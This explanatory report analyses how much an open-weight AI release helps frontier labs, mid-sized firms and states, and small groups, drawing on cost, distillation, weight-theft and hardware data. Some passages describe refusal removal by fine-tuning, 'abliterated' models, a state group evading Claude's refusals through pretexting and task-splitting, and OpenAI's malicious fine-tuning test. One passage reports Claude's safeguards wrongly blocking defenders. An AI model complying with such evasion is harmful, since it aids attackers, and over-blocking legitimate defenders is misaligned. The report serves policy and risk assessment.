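# Why the counterfactual uplift of an open-weight AI release differs by actor

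## What counterfactual uplift means and which actors are compared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through the developer's service, usually a website or a programming interface (API).

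Counterfactual uplift is what a particular actor can do with a released model beyond what that actor could have done without the model. The uplift depends heavily on who the actor is. A laboratory that already owns a better model gains little, while a hospital, a small ministry or a criminal gang may gain something it could not have obtained otherwise.

### Open weights and why nobody can recall them

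Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that dividing models into open and closed is a simplification. A developer can widen access in stages, and can publish the weights while keeping the training data and code private. They keep the two-way split because many of the risks people associate with open models arise at a single point, when the developer gives up exclusive control of the weights.

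No developer can undo that step, whereas the owner of a closed model can ban an account, tighten a filter or shut the service down. A platform such as Hugging Face, where most people go to download models, can delete a listing, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) regards this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could take the file down. Fixes are also harder to enforce, because a fix to a closed model reaches every user at once, but nobody has to install the corrected version of an open one.

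Users can remove or avoid most safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans) once a model's weights are public. Monitoring and bans don't work on a copy that runs on the user's own machine, and a user can remove refusal training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. A developer therefore has to estimate the uplift before the release, because it can do little about a bad estimate afterwards.

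### From counterfactual possession to marginal risk

The idea predates the current generation of open models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would guard against misuse. A publication helps an attacker only if the attacker would otherwise lack the knowledge, so they considered "counterfactual possession", which is whether the attacker already has the knowledge or could get it another way, such as by independent discovery. They then considered whether the attacker can absorb and apply the knowledge.

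These two conditions are in tension. A highly skilled organisation can apply almost anything it reads but might well have worked it out alone, while an unskilled one would never have worked it out but cannot use it. The gain is largest for actors of intermediate skill, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". They also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, because every researcher could use it and then no one's decision would matter. The same issue arises in the debate on open weights as replacement time, the time until another developer would have openly released an equal model.

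Using open weights takes less skill than using a research paper but requires hardware. A reader has to turn a paper into a working system, while the weights are already most of one.

Kapoor and colleagues apply this comparison to open models and call the result marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds over a stated baseline. In their six-step method, the analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence of added risk, judges how easily new defences could meet it, and sets out the remaining assumptions. The first step includes the actor because individual hackers and state-sponsored teams use different methods and have different resources. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They do not call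 those six wrong, but the studies cannot show on their own that open models add risk.

Two cases that Kapoor and his co-authors worked through show how much marginal risk depends on the actor. They judged it low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because capable attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People with the skill had long been able to make such images in Photoshop, but an image model fine-tuned on a particular person lets a user with no skill produce them, so the added capability went to people whose earlier options were poor. The judgement on vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and rests on the models of that time and on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In the summary that Stanford HAI published alongside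 the paper, Kapoor and his co-authors warned that low marginal risk then did not prove low risk later.

The framework also lacks a way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, as its designers acknowledge. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, partly filled this gap by applying the marginal approach to benefits as well as risks. It did so in a report on open models (NTIA, 2024), which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for and the agency issued on 30 July 2024.

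NTIA's *Background* chapter counts a risk or benefit of open-weight models as marginal only if it is greater than that of closed models, of existing technology such as search engines and smaller models, and of earlier open-weight releases. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe models does not justify distributing another. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence in 2024 either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and advised the government to monitor. NTIA acknowledged that this position has a drawback, because researchers mostly study models that are already out, and the evidence that would justify withholding a model may therefore arrive only after its release.

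### Three classes of actor

The instruction to name the actor doesn't specify how finely to distinguish between actors. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026 and found little agreement among them. The policy of Magic, a US developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Other policies refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not taken part in this work, although they have the least control over their models after release.

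Zhang proposes describing each adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sorts people who might steal model weights into five tiers, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable state agencies. Its second tier is one proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Such schemes suit the design of a test for a particular attack. To compare what actors gain from a release, a coarser sorting is enough, based on whether they could train a comparable model and, if not, what resources they have to run someone else's.

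Compute-rich actors are the developers and states with the chips and staff to train models near the frontier. There are few of them because these models are expensive to develop. Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Firms and states without frontier compute have budgets, engineers and often servers, but cannot train a frontier model or will not pay to. A release saves them the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that the Llama 2 series, which Meta released in 2023, took 3.3 million hours of processor time to train, or about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Frontier models have since become much more expensive to train. NTIA notes that adapting a finished model usually takes much less computing power and technical knowledge than training one.

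The remaining class is small groups and individuals. Some are hostile, such as fraudsters, lone hackers and terrorist cells. Others do defensive or otherwise useful work, such as academic researchers, nonprofits and volunteers who maintain widely used software. They are grouped together because they have similar means, but their alternatives to an open-weight model differ. A closed model's safeguards are meant to stop the fraudster and let the volunteer through, so the same open-weight model can be more useful to the fraudster. How much more depends on how well the safeguards hold, and Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed model is safe just because it is closed.

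### The formula and an example

Let V_a(x) be what actor *a* can achieve with model *x*, let R be the release, and let B_a be the actor's best alternative, the most useful model or method that it could obtain if the developer had not released the weights. The uplift for actor *a* is then

max(V_a(R), V_a(B_a)) − V_a(B_a)

The first term is the value of the better of the actor's two options after the release, and the second is the value of what it already had. The result is never negative, because an actor can ignore a release that is worse than its present tools. V carries the subscript *a* because two actors may value the same model differently. For example, if the law forbids a hospital from sending patient records off-site, even the best closed model may be worth nothing to it for work on those records.

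Suppose a single scale measures capability and a new open-weight model scores 90 on it. Suppose also, for now, that every actor can use the model fully.

| Actor | Best alternative | Release | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | 100 (its own model) | 90 | 0 |
| Firm without frontier compute | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Small group | 60 | 90 | 30 |

Limits on hardware and skill reduce these gains. The firm rents adequate servers and gets 88 from the model, so its gain falls to 8. The small group can run only a cut-down version on a few graphics cards and gets 65, so its gain falls to 5. The firm now gains more than the group, although the release is the same. If the group had reached only 55, it would have kept its old tools and gained nothing. A test of uplift on people can be misread for the same reason, because its result applies to participants with a particular skill level, equipment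 and alternative, and changes when any of these changes.

The choice of baseline also changes the uplift figures. Suppose that developers had raised the public floor, the most capable model that anyone can download at a given date, from 60 to 90 in five releases of 6 points each. A small group that always takes the newest open model gains 6 points from each release. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, but the group has gained 30 points in total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let the absolute risk climb without anyone noticing, and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive releases. A developer who reports only the uplift from one release leaves out the rise of the floor over several years.

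The formula misses some effects. It measures capability but not competitive position, so the frontier developer with an uplift of zero may still lose customers to firms that now run the free model. It also treats the release and the alternative as substitutes, though they sometimes work together. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. In that case, even an actor with access to a stronger closed model gains from a weaker open one. A larger gain in capability also does not always bring more harm or benefit. If a dangerous task becomes feasible at 85 on the capability scale, an actor who moves from 80 to 90 becomes able to do it, but one who moves from 50 to 80 does not.

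The formula helps identify comparisons that consider only one actor's alternatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes scaling precautions to how a release compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive checks for models that exceed it and lighter checks for models well below it. That is sensible for a user who can buy the closed frontier model and use it for the same purpose. A release that scores 75 when the best closed model scores 100 would qualify for the lighter checks, and it gives the firm in the example no uplift. But the small group gains 15 points if it can run the model, and if the group is hostile, it may be among the users that the closed developer turns away.

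This report tests the prediction that an open-weight release most helps actors that can use the weights but have no good alternative. An actor that lacks an alternative but also has no chips and no engineers gains nothing, because it cannot run the model. Whether small groups or mid-sized firms and states come closer to meeting both conditions is an empirical question that depends first on what each could obtain without the release.

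## What each actor could use if the weights were not released

An actor that cannot download a particular open-weight model has five other ways to get something like it. It can train its own model, pay to use a closed one, download an earlier open-weight model, copy a closed model by training on its outputs, or steal a closed model's weights. The best option depends on how much the actor can spend, so it is very different for a national laboratory and a volunteer programmer.

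### Training a model

Published training costs run from a few thousand dollars to a reported $100 million. At the low end, *Puro-2B* (2026) claims to have trained a small language model on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090, using about 22,500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). *EngGPT2* (2026), which presents its model as "sovereign", estimates about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000 for the whole process.

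DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek built R1, took 2.788 million GPU-hours for its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. DeepSeek's technical report puts the cost of that run at $5.6 million. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a report that OpenAI spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, a closed frontier model.

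| Model | GPU-hours | Published or reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 22,500 | under $5,090 |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 | about €500,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Llama 2 series | 3.3 million | about $6 million |
| GPT-4 (closed) | undisclosed | up to $100 million |

The cost figures for open models are low estimates. DeepSeek's figure covers one successful run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts and salaries. It also comes to about $2 per GPU-hour, which is a rental price, and the EngGPT2 team assumes the same rate in euros. A developer that has to buy its chips needs far more money upfront.

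The NSA, CISA and FBI object to DeepSeek's figure on other grounds. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they call it misleading because it omits the cost of the training data that DeepSeek allegedly extracted from American models.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding from these prices that a wide range of states and private organisations could have afforded to build the leading open models. If so, many firms and governments could train their own, and a release would just save them money. But only a team that already knows how to build a model like DeepSeek-V3 could do so for a few million dollars.

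Cheaper projects end up much further from the frontier. The EngGPT2 run used about 5.7 × 10^22 computing operations. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, according to an estimate cited by Pilz et al., so it used at least 175 times as many. EngGPT2 was trained three years later, but better algorithms make up only part of that difference.

Downloading released weights costs nothing, compared with the sums above. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, before publishing the weights. But the training cost saved overstates what most users gain, because a hospital or a small ministry would never have trained a trillion-parameter model. Without the release, it would have rented a closed model or used an older open one.

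### How falling costs spread capabilities

Training costs fall every year, so an actor that cannot afford a given model today may be able to build one later. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a short model. An investment of *i* dollars buys a quantity of computing *b*, which depends on hardware prices: b = f_h(i). That computing then yields a performance *p*, which depends on the quality of the algorithms: p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

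p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c is compute efficiency, the rate at which money turns into performance. Since hardware and algorithms both improve, f_c rises over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, and in 2021 it cost $5.

The rise has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the actors with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first.

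According to the rates that the three researchers collected, graphics processors doubled in computing power per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image classification every nine months. At those rates, hardware would become 2.8 times as cost-effective over three years and algorithms 16 times as efficient, which together would cut the price about 45-fold. A $100 million model would then cost about $2.2 million to reproduce. Language models may improve at a different pace, so this calculation is only illustrative.

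Pilz and his co-authors describe three actors who reach a "Capability X" at different times. A large investor reaches it first. A secondary actor, such as a company with a moderate budget, reaches it after further gains in efficiency. An individual reaches it last, when the other two have moved well beyond it.

An individual who would have waited years for training to become affordable can use Capability X on the day the weights are released, if they have the hardware to run the model. A large investor could have paid for training without waiting.

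### Do compute-rich actors gain almost nothing?

In the model's simplest form, a compute-rich actor gains nothing from a release. If all developers share the same f_c, the one that spends the most has the best model and has no use for a model released by anyone who spent less. This form assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions later in the paper.

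The claim is stronger without the first assumption, because a bigger budget widens the lead beyond what efficiency alone would give. The largest developers doubled their spending on training about every two years, and the reported cost of OpenAI's models rose from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. In November 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported figures of hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars at OpenAI and Anthropic, the US developer of the closed Claude models.

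The main exception concerns the second assumption. Leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret, which usually favours them, but a rival with less computing may find something that they missed. Moonshot published MuonClip, a procedure that it credits with keeping Kimi K2's training stable throughout. Before releasing Kimi K3, the successor to K2, it also published two changes to the model's design. Kimi Delta Attention reduces the memory and computation that long texts require for attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another. Attention Residuals lets each layer, or processing stage, draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot claims that these and other changes yielded about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of computing.

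A method like that can help a rich laboratory more than its inventor. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly at high compute. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an extreme case of the second kind, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Multi-query attention, a later refinement, saved almost nothing in training.

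This gain comes from the paper, however, not the weights. A developer can publish its methods and keep the model private, and Moonshot described both design changes before it released Kimi K3. The weights also let others check that the method works and see details that the paper leaves out.

Saved engineering is a smaller exception. Even the richest laboratory needs ordinary models to generate practice problems or filter data, and using an existing one frees its staff for other work. There is little direct evidence of this. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce asserts that many US companies have trained on the outputs of Chinese models, but names none. The US agencies list gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, among the models from which Moonshot extracted data, so open weights may have helped a developer capable of building Kimi K3.

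Lower prices are the last exception. Chinese open-weight models have undercut American ones on price for two years, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A large company that uses AI throughout its business therefore pays less.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) questions whether the leading developers will keep their lead. In its researchers' analysis, each additional dollar of computing buys less performance, so "meek" models built on modest budgets approach the best ones over time. Pilz and colleagues allow for something similar when a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits did by the early 2000s. Near a ceiling, a release adds little for anyone, because smaller developers can reach the same level themselves. The MIT argument therefore lowers the estimated uplift for firms and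 secondary developers and barely changes it for the leaders.

The claim holds for capability, and the exceptions mostly concern cost and speed. It is weaker for states than for companies, because a state with frontier laboratories also contains many organisations that lack them. In November 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it.

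The case shows that weights reach users whom the developer has prohibited. It is poor evidence that Llama gave the Chinese military a capability it would otherwise have lacked, although many people read the report as proof that American open models were arming a rival. The researchers could have used a Chinese model instead, since China already had companies that could train comparable models and Alibaba had been publishing the weights of its Qwen models since 2023. Their dataset was tiny, and Reuters found no confirmation that the chatbot was in service. Both countries now have models far more capable than Llama 2.

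### Hosted closed models and earlier open ones

Without the release, most firms and individuals could realistically either rent access to a model or download an older open-weight one. A hosted closed model is usually the most capable option and the easiest to use, since the user needs no chips and pays by subscription or by volume. But the provider decides who may use it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Domestic customers can lose access too. OpenAI has announced that it will withdraw its models from Cursor, a company that makes coding software.

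Anyone with suitable hardware can use earlier open-weight models, which no one can withdraw. By the autumn of 2026, these models were already highly capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced an open model of 2.8 trillion parameters, with the weights to follow by 27 July. Moonshot says the model trails the best closed models overall but claims that, in its own tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If those results are even roughly right, a new open release has to be very good to give a well-equipped user anything new.

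Open-weight models that are already public are also available without safeguards. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy in which someone has disabled the tendency to refuse (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). A search for that word on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. A hostile group therefore doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards itself, and its baseline is the best of these copies that it can run.

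### Copying a closed model through its outputs

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model lets a developer acquire part of a capability without repeating the research that produced it, but it usually breaks the provider's terms of use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

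| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, automated grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, coordination of tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

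If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion tokens, or less than 0.05% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2. Copying at that scale cannot replace the expensive first stage of training, but it can supply the much smaller and more valuable set of worked examples used at the end, when a model learns to reason and use tools. Anthropic says that copying on a large scale requires advanced chips. Copying is therefore an option mainly for developers that are already strong, and a small group would do better to download the model that such a developer releases.

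In September 2026, the US agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

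The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China.

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a statement the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issued on 27 July, calls the accusations baseless and a double standard, given that American companies distil Chinese models too. The foreign ministry rejected the September advisory in similarly general terms. The Next Web pointed out that the foreign ministry did not answer the specific allegations and that, as far as is publicly known, the companies did not either. The practice is not exclusive to Chinese companies. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese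 AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to training xAI's models on OpenAI's output.

Whatever its true scale, copying changes the baseline for everyone else, because a developer that distils a closed model and then publishes the weights passes on some of the closed model's abilities to people who could never have distilled it themselves. Distillation may also become harder if providers follow the agencies' advice to vary their answers, shorten visible reasoning and send suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them.

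### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model and can use it without the provider's monitoring. In 2024, RAND set out five levels of attacker, which differ in the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | up to $10,000 |
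| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About ten professionals, several months | up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | About 100 people, a year | up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, with top priority | About 1,000 people, several years | up to $1 billion |

Small groups fall into the first two levels and have little chance of stealing weights from a competent developer. A fraudster therefore could not turn to a stolen model unless somebody else stole and leaked it. Crime syndicates at the third level might succeed against a careless company or with an insider's help.

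An operation at level 4 can cost a state more than the published price of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, so stealing a model makes sense only if it is much better than anything available for download. A state that succeeds gains nothing from a weaker open release. One that fails, or would rather not risk the attempt, must rely on its own laboratories or on models that are already public. Outsiders rarely know whether a state has stolen such a model, so an estimate of what it gains from a release has to allow for both possibilities.

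### Why hosted access serves hostile actors badly

A criminal can rent the same closed model as anyone else, but the provider may refuse the request, notice a pattern of misuse, close the account or report the user. Organised customers get around some of these controls. Anthropic found that the companies copying Claude bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one, and that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A lone fraudster can buy from a reseller too, but runs a greater risk of losing access in the middle of a job.

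Some of the strongest models are no longer sold to the public. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity skills, only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable brought some of its abilities to the general public. From then on, the best closed model was not the best one an outsider could rent, so an open-weight release could be weaker than the first but stronger than the second.

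Suppose a closed model scores 100 on cybersecurity tasks for a vetted customer. An ordinary user gets 70 because the provider blocks the riskier functions, and a hostile user who evades some of the blocks gets 75. A developer then releases an open-weight model that scores 80. The vetted customer gains nothing, the hostile user gains 5 points, and the ordinary user gains 10. Comparing the release only with the closed model's full score of 100 would show a 20-point deficit and miss both gains.

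Safeguards on closed models can block honest outsiders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to reverse engineer the attack with Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

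Hostile users can still gain access to closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it considers a Chinese state operation, had used its coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The operators got past the model's refusals by posing as a security company and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and closed the accounts over the following days.

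The group chose a closed model, even though using it could expose them and DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were all free to download by then. This suggests that for a skilled state team in 2025, hosted access was the better option even with monitoring, and the open models of the day offered little extra.

A second case, in biology, came in September 2026, when Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. That description covers a range of conduct and does not show how much anyone learned from the model.

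Both cases are known because a provider was monitoring the use of its model. Nobody keeps comparable records for models that run on users' own computers, so a count of known incidents would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, whether or not they are. The cases do show that a hostile actor's best alternative to open weights is better than no model but worse than full access to a closed one. How close it comes to full access depends on the actor's skill at evasion and how much it would lose if caught.

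### OpenAI's test of its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI measured several of these alternatives before it released the gpt-oss models. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

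They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Such an adversary would be a well-funded organisation, and a small group would get less out of the same weights.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general science questions held up. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked. The training data included protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

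They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge in biology | One point better than o3, comparable to Kimi K2 |
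| Finding errors in lab protocols | Worse than o3, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse than o3, level with the three open models |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse than o3, clearly better than the open models |
| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar to o3, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
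| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, as for every model |

Cybersecurity training hardly helped. The model failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily, which OpenAI's general training had already tried to correct. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75% success rate. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network could not.

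Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison is biased in both directions. The researchers did not give the other open models the same malicious training, which understated what an attacker could already do and made gpt-oss look more novel than it was. But they also used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it. A group that could get past only some of o3's safeguards would have gained more from gpt-oss than the comparison suggests. The study measured the models' scores, not the success of people who used them.

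Much of this evidence is now out of date. The researchers wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish. The following month, Anthropic caught GTG-1002 using Claude for most of such an operation, and by July 2026 OpenAI's own agents had broken into a real company. In February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang notes. The open models used for comparison are also outdated, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have both released stronger ones.

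The method still works if the baselines are current. A developer that repeated the test in October 2026 would have to compare its model with Kimi K3. It would also have to choose a closed baseline, either Mythos, which only approved organisations may use, or Fable, which outsiders can buy.

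## The hardware and engineering needed to run the weights

A downloaded model is a set of files, and it cannot answer a question until someone loads them onto suitable hardware and runs software that passes text in and out. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability from access. A release makes a model available to everyone, but only people with enough computing power and technical skill have access to it. For an actor without that computing power and skill, V_a(R) in the formula falls well below the score the developer advertises.

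### How much memory the weights take up

While a model runs, its weights normally sit in the fast memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs). The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Engineers can reduce this by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), but the model loses some accuracy.

The model card for a leading open-weight model, Z.AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists 753 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 377 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB at the same precision. A common type of AI server has eight Nvidia H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total.

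| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 16 | 1,506 GB | more than one H200 server |
| GLM-5.3 (as released) | 8 | 753 GB | one H200 server |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 377 GB | part of one H200 server |
| Kimi K3 (as released) | 4 | 1,400 GB | two H200 servers, or one with eight newer B300 GPUs |

The actual files are larger because developers usually leave part of a model at higher precision. vLLM's *GLM-5.3*, a guide to running the model, describes a 4-bit version of about 465 GB. Another 4-bit version, GPUStack's *GLM-5.3-W4A8*, runs on four GPUs, so one server can hold two copies. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB.

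A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Solaiman and colleagues put the total at around 20% more than the weights alone, which gives about 900 GB for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits and 1.9 TB for Kimi K3. Very long inputs need more memory. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, advises setting aside 80 to 160 GB for GLM-5.3's maximum input of a million tokens.

Both models are mixtures of experts, so they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, under 4% of its 2.8 trillion. This keeps the computation per token modest for a model of its size, but a user still has to store all the parameters. Moonshot also trained the model to work at 4 bits, so users cannot halve the memory it needs by rounding from 8 bits to 4, as they can with GLM-5.3.

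### Software and speed

Serving software splits a model across GPUs, queues the requests and returns the answers. The two best-known free programs are vLLM and SGLang. Kimi K3's design broke most of the assumptions built into such software, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). The SGLang developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have a working version ready on release day, along with a free tool for training the model further. Others can therefore run the model without doing the hardest engineering themselves.

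Running the model still took some engineering. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) warned that the software depended on so many unfinished components that only its ready-made packages would work at launch. One user who ran the model on two H200 servers posted a report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. vLLM put about 130 GB of weights on each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB, leaving too little memory for text, so the user switched to SGLang. That worked only after the user specified which network connection each server should use and moved some temporary files that 16 processes were trying to write at once. Few people other than engineers who work with GPU clusters would recognise these problems.

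The finished system produced 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, so a million tokens would take over 16 hours. vLLM reports up to 370 tokens per second per user on 16 Nvidia GPUs, which cuts the time to as little as 45 minutes. That speed depends on speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them.

Slow hardware reduces what a model can do before a deadline. Z.AI tested models on ExploitGym, a set of 869 software-exploitation tasks, and adjusted the time limits for each model's typical speed. Kimi K3, at 40 tokens per second, solved 36 tasks in two hours and 70 in six. Z.AI ran the test itself and included rival models, but this comparison is between two runs of the same model. By this measure, an actor whose hardware ran the model at a third of the speed would have solved about half as many tasks in six hours.

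### Buying, renting and paying by the token

Solaiman and colleagues priced an H200 at about $32,000 in early 2025, so eight cost about $256,000, not including the server, electricity and staff. Renting avoids the upfront cost. Runpod charges about $72 an hour for a server with eight B300s that can run Kimi K3, whether or not the customer is using it, and estimates that setup takes an hour. Spheron's *Kimi-K3 GPU Requirements* lists a price from $59.76.

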